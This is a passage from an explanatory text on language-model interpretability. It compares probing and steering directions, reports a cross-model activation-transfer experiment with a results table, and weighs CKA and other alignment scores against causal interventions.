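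Probing and steering can work best with different directions, even within one model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares directions for the same property, ranging from those suited to a probe to the difference between two groups' average hidden states. The best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for probing was. So a probe's direction may not be the best one to change when testing whether the model uses a property.

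Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tested similarity, mapping and intervention on the same models. He trained a small neural network to map one model's middle-layer hidden state for a question to another model's. To score the map, he checked whether, among 20 questions, the result was closest to the right one. For the intervention, he inserted the mapped state into the second model while it responded to an empty prompt, and checked whether the generated text was closest to the original question. As a control, he inserted the state for a different question.

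| From → to | Right question after mapping | Right question in generated text | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 0.5B → Mistral 7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral 7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 0.5B → FLAN-T5 | 5% | not tested | |

Chance is 5% for both kinds of match. The map found the right question about equally often for the first three pairs, but only one of them showed an effect on the generated text. That effect was modest, at 7 successes in 30 trials, and the trials were not fully independent because they consisted of ten questions repeated three times. The text also rarely answered the question. Given the state for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle. The transfer apparently preserved the general subject but not the specific content.

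Mistral 7B may still be able to use such information despite the failures. Cárdenas Piepereit points out that the intervention may have targeted the wrong layer, or that compressing the model's weights may have interfered. Negative results from interventions are often ambiguous in this way. In the in-context learning study, cutting the connection from colon to label reduced accuracy only slightly, perhaps because the same information arrived by another route.

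The experiment also shows that raw CKA can be misleading. Between Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, CKA in the middle layers was about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.81 for untrained copies. Neighbour overlap was instead higher for the trained models, at 0.18–0.30, than for the untrained copies, at about 0.05. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low trained CKA to a few very large coordinates. The high untrained CKA is probably inflated by chance, because the comparison used at most 48 concepts.

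### The case for alignment scores

People who use alignment scores can accept most of this and still defend the scores as a first step. A kernel score needs no labels or training, so it cannot memorise the texts as a learned map can. Once the hidden states are available, scoring all 80 layers of a large model takes seconds. Almudévar and Ortega, who favour trained maps, concede that standard scores avoid the practical problems of such maps: noise from optimisation, arbitrary thresholds, and results that depend on how powerful the map is.

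An intervention, by contrast, requires a hypothesis about which property to change, at which token and in which layer. With 80 layers and dozens of tokens, there are thousands of places to try, and a layer curve can help researchers choose where to start. In the in-context learning study, the researchers inferred a possible order of steps from the curves and could then test it by cutting connections.

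This is a good reason to use the scores to choose experiments, but a weaker reason to use them to rule layers out. A layer with a low score may still hold the content, and the model may still use it there, so a search limited to the best-matching layers could miss the layer where the content is used. When labels are available, adding a linear probe at every layer reduces this risk with little extra work.
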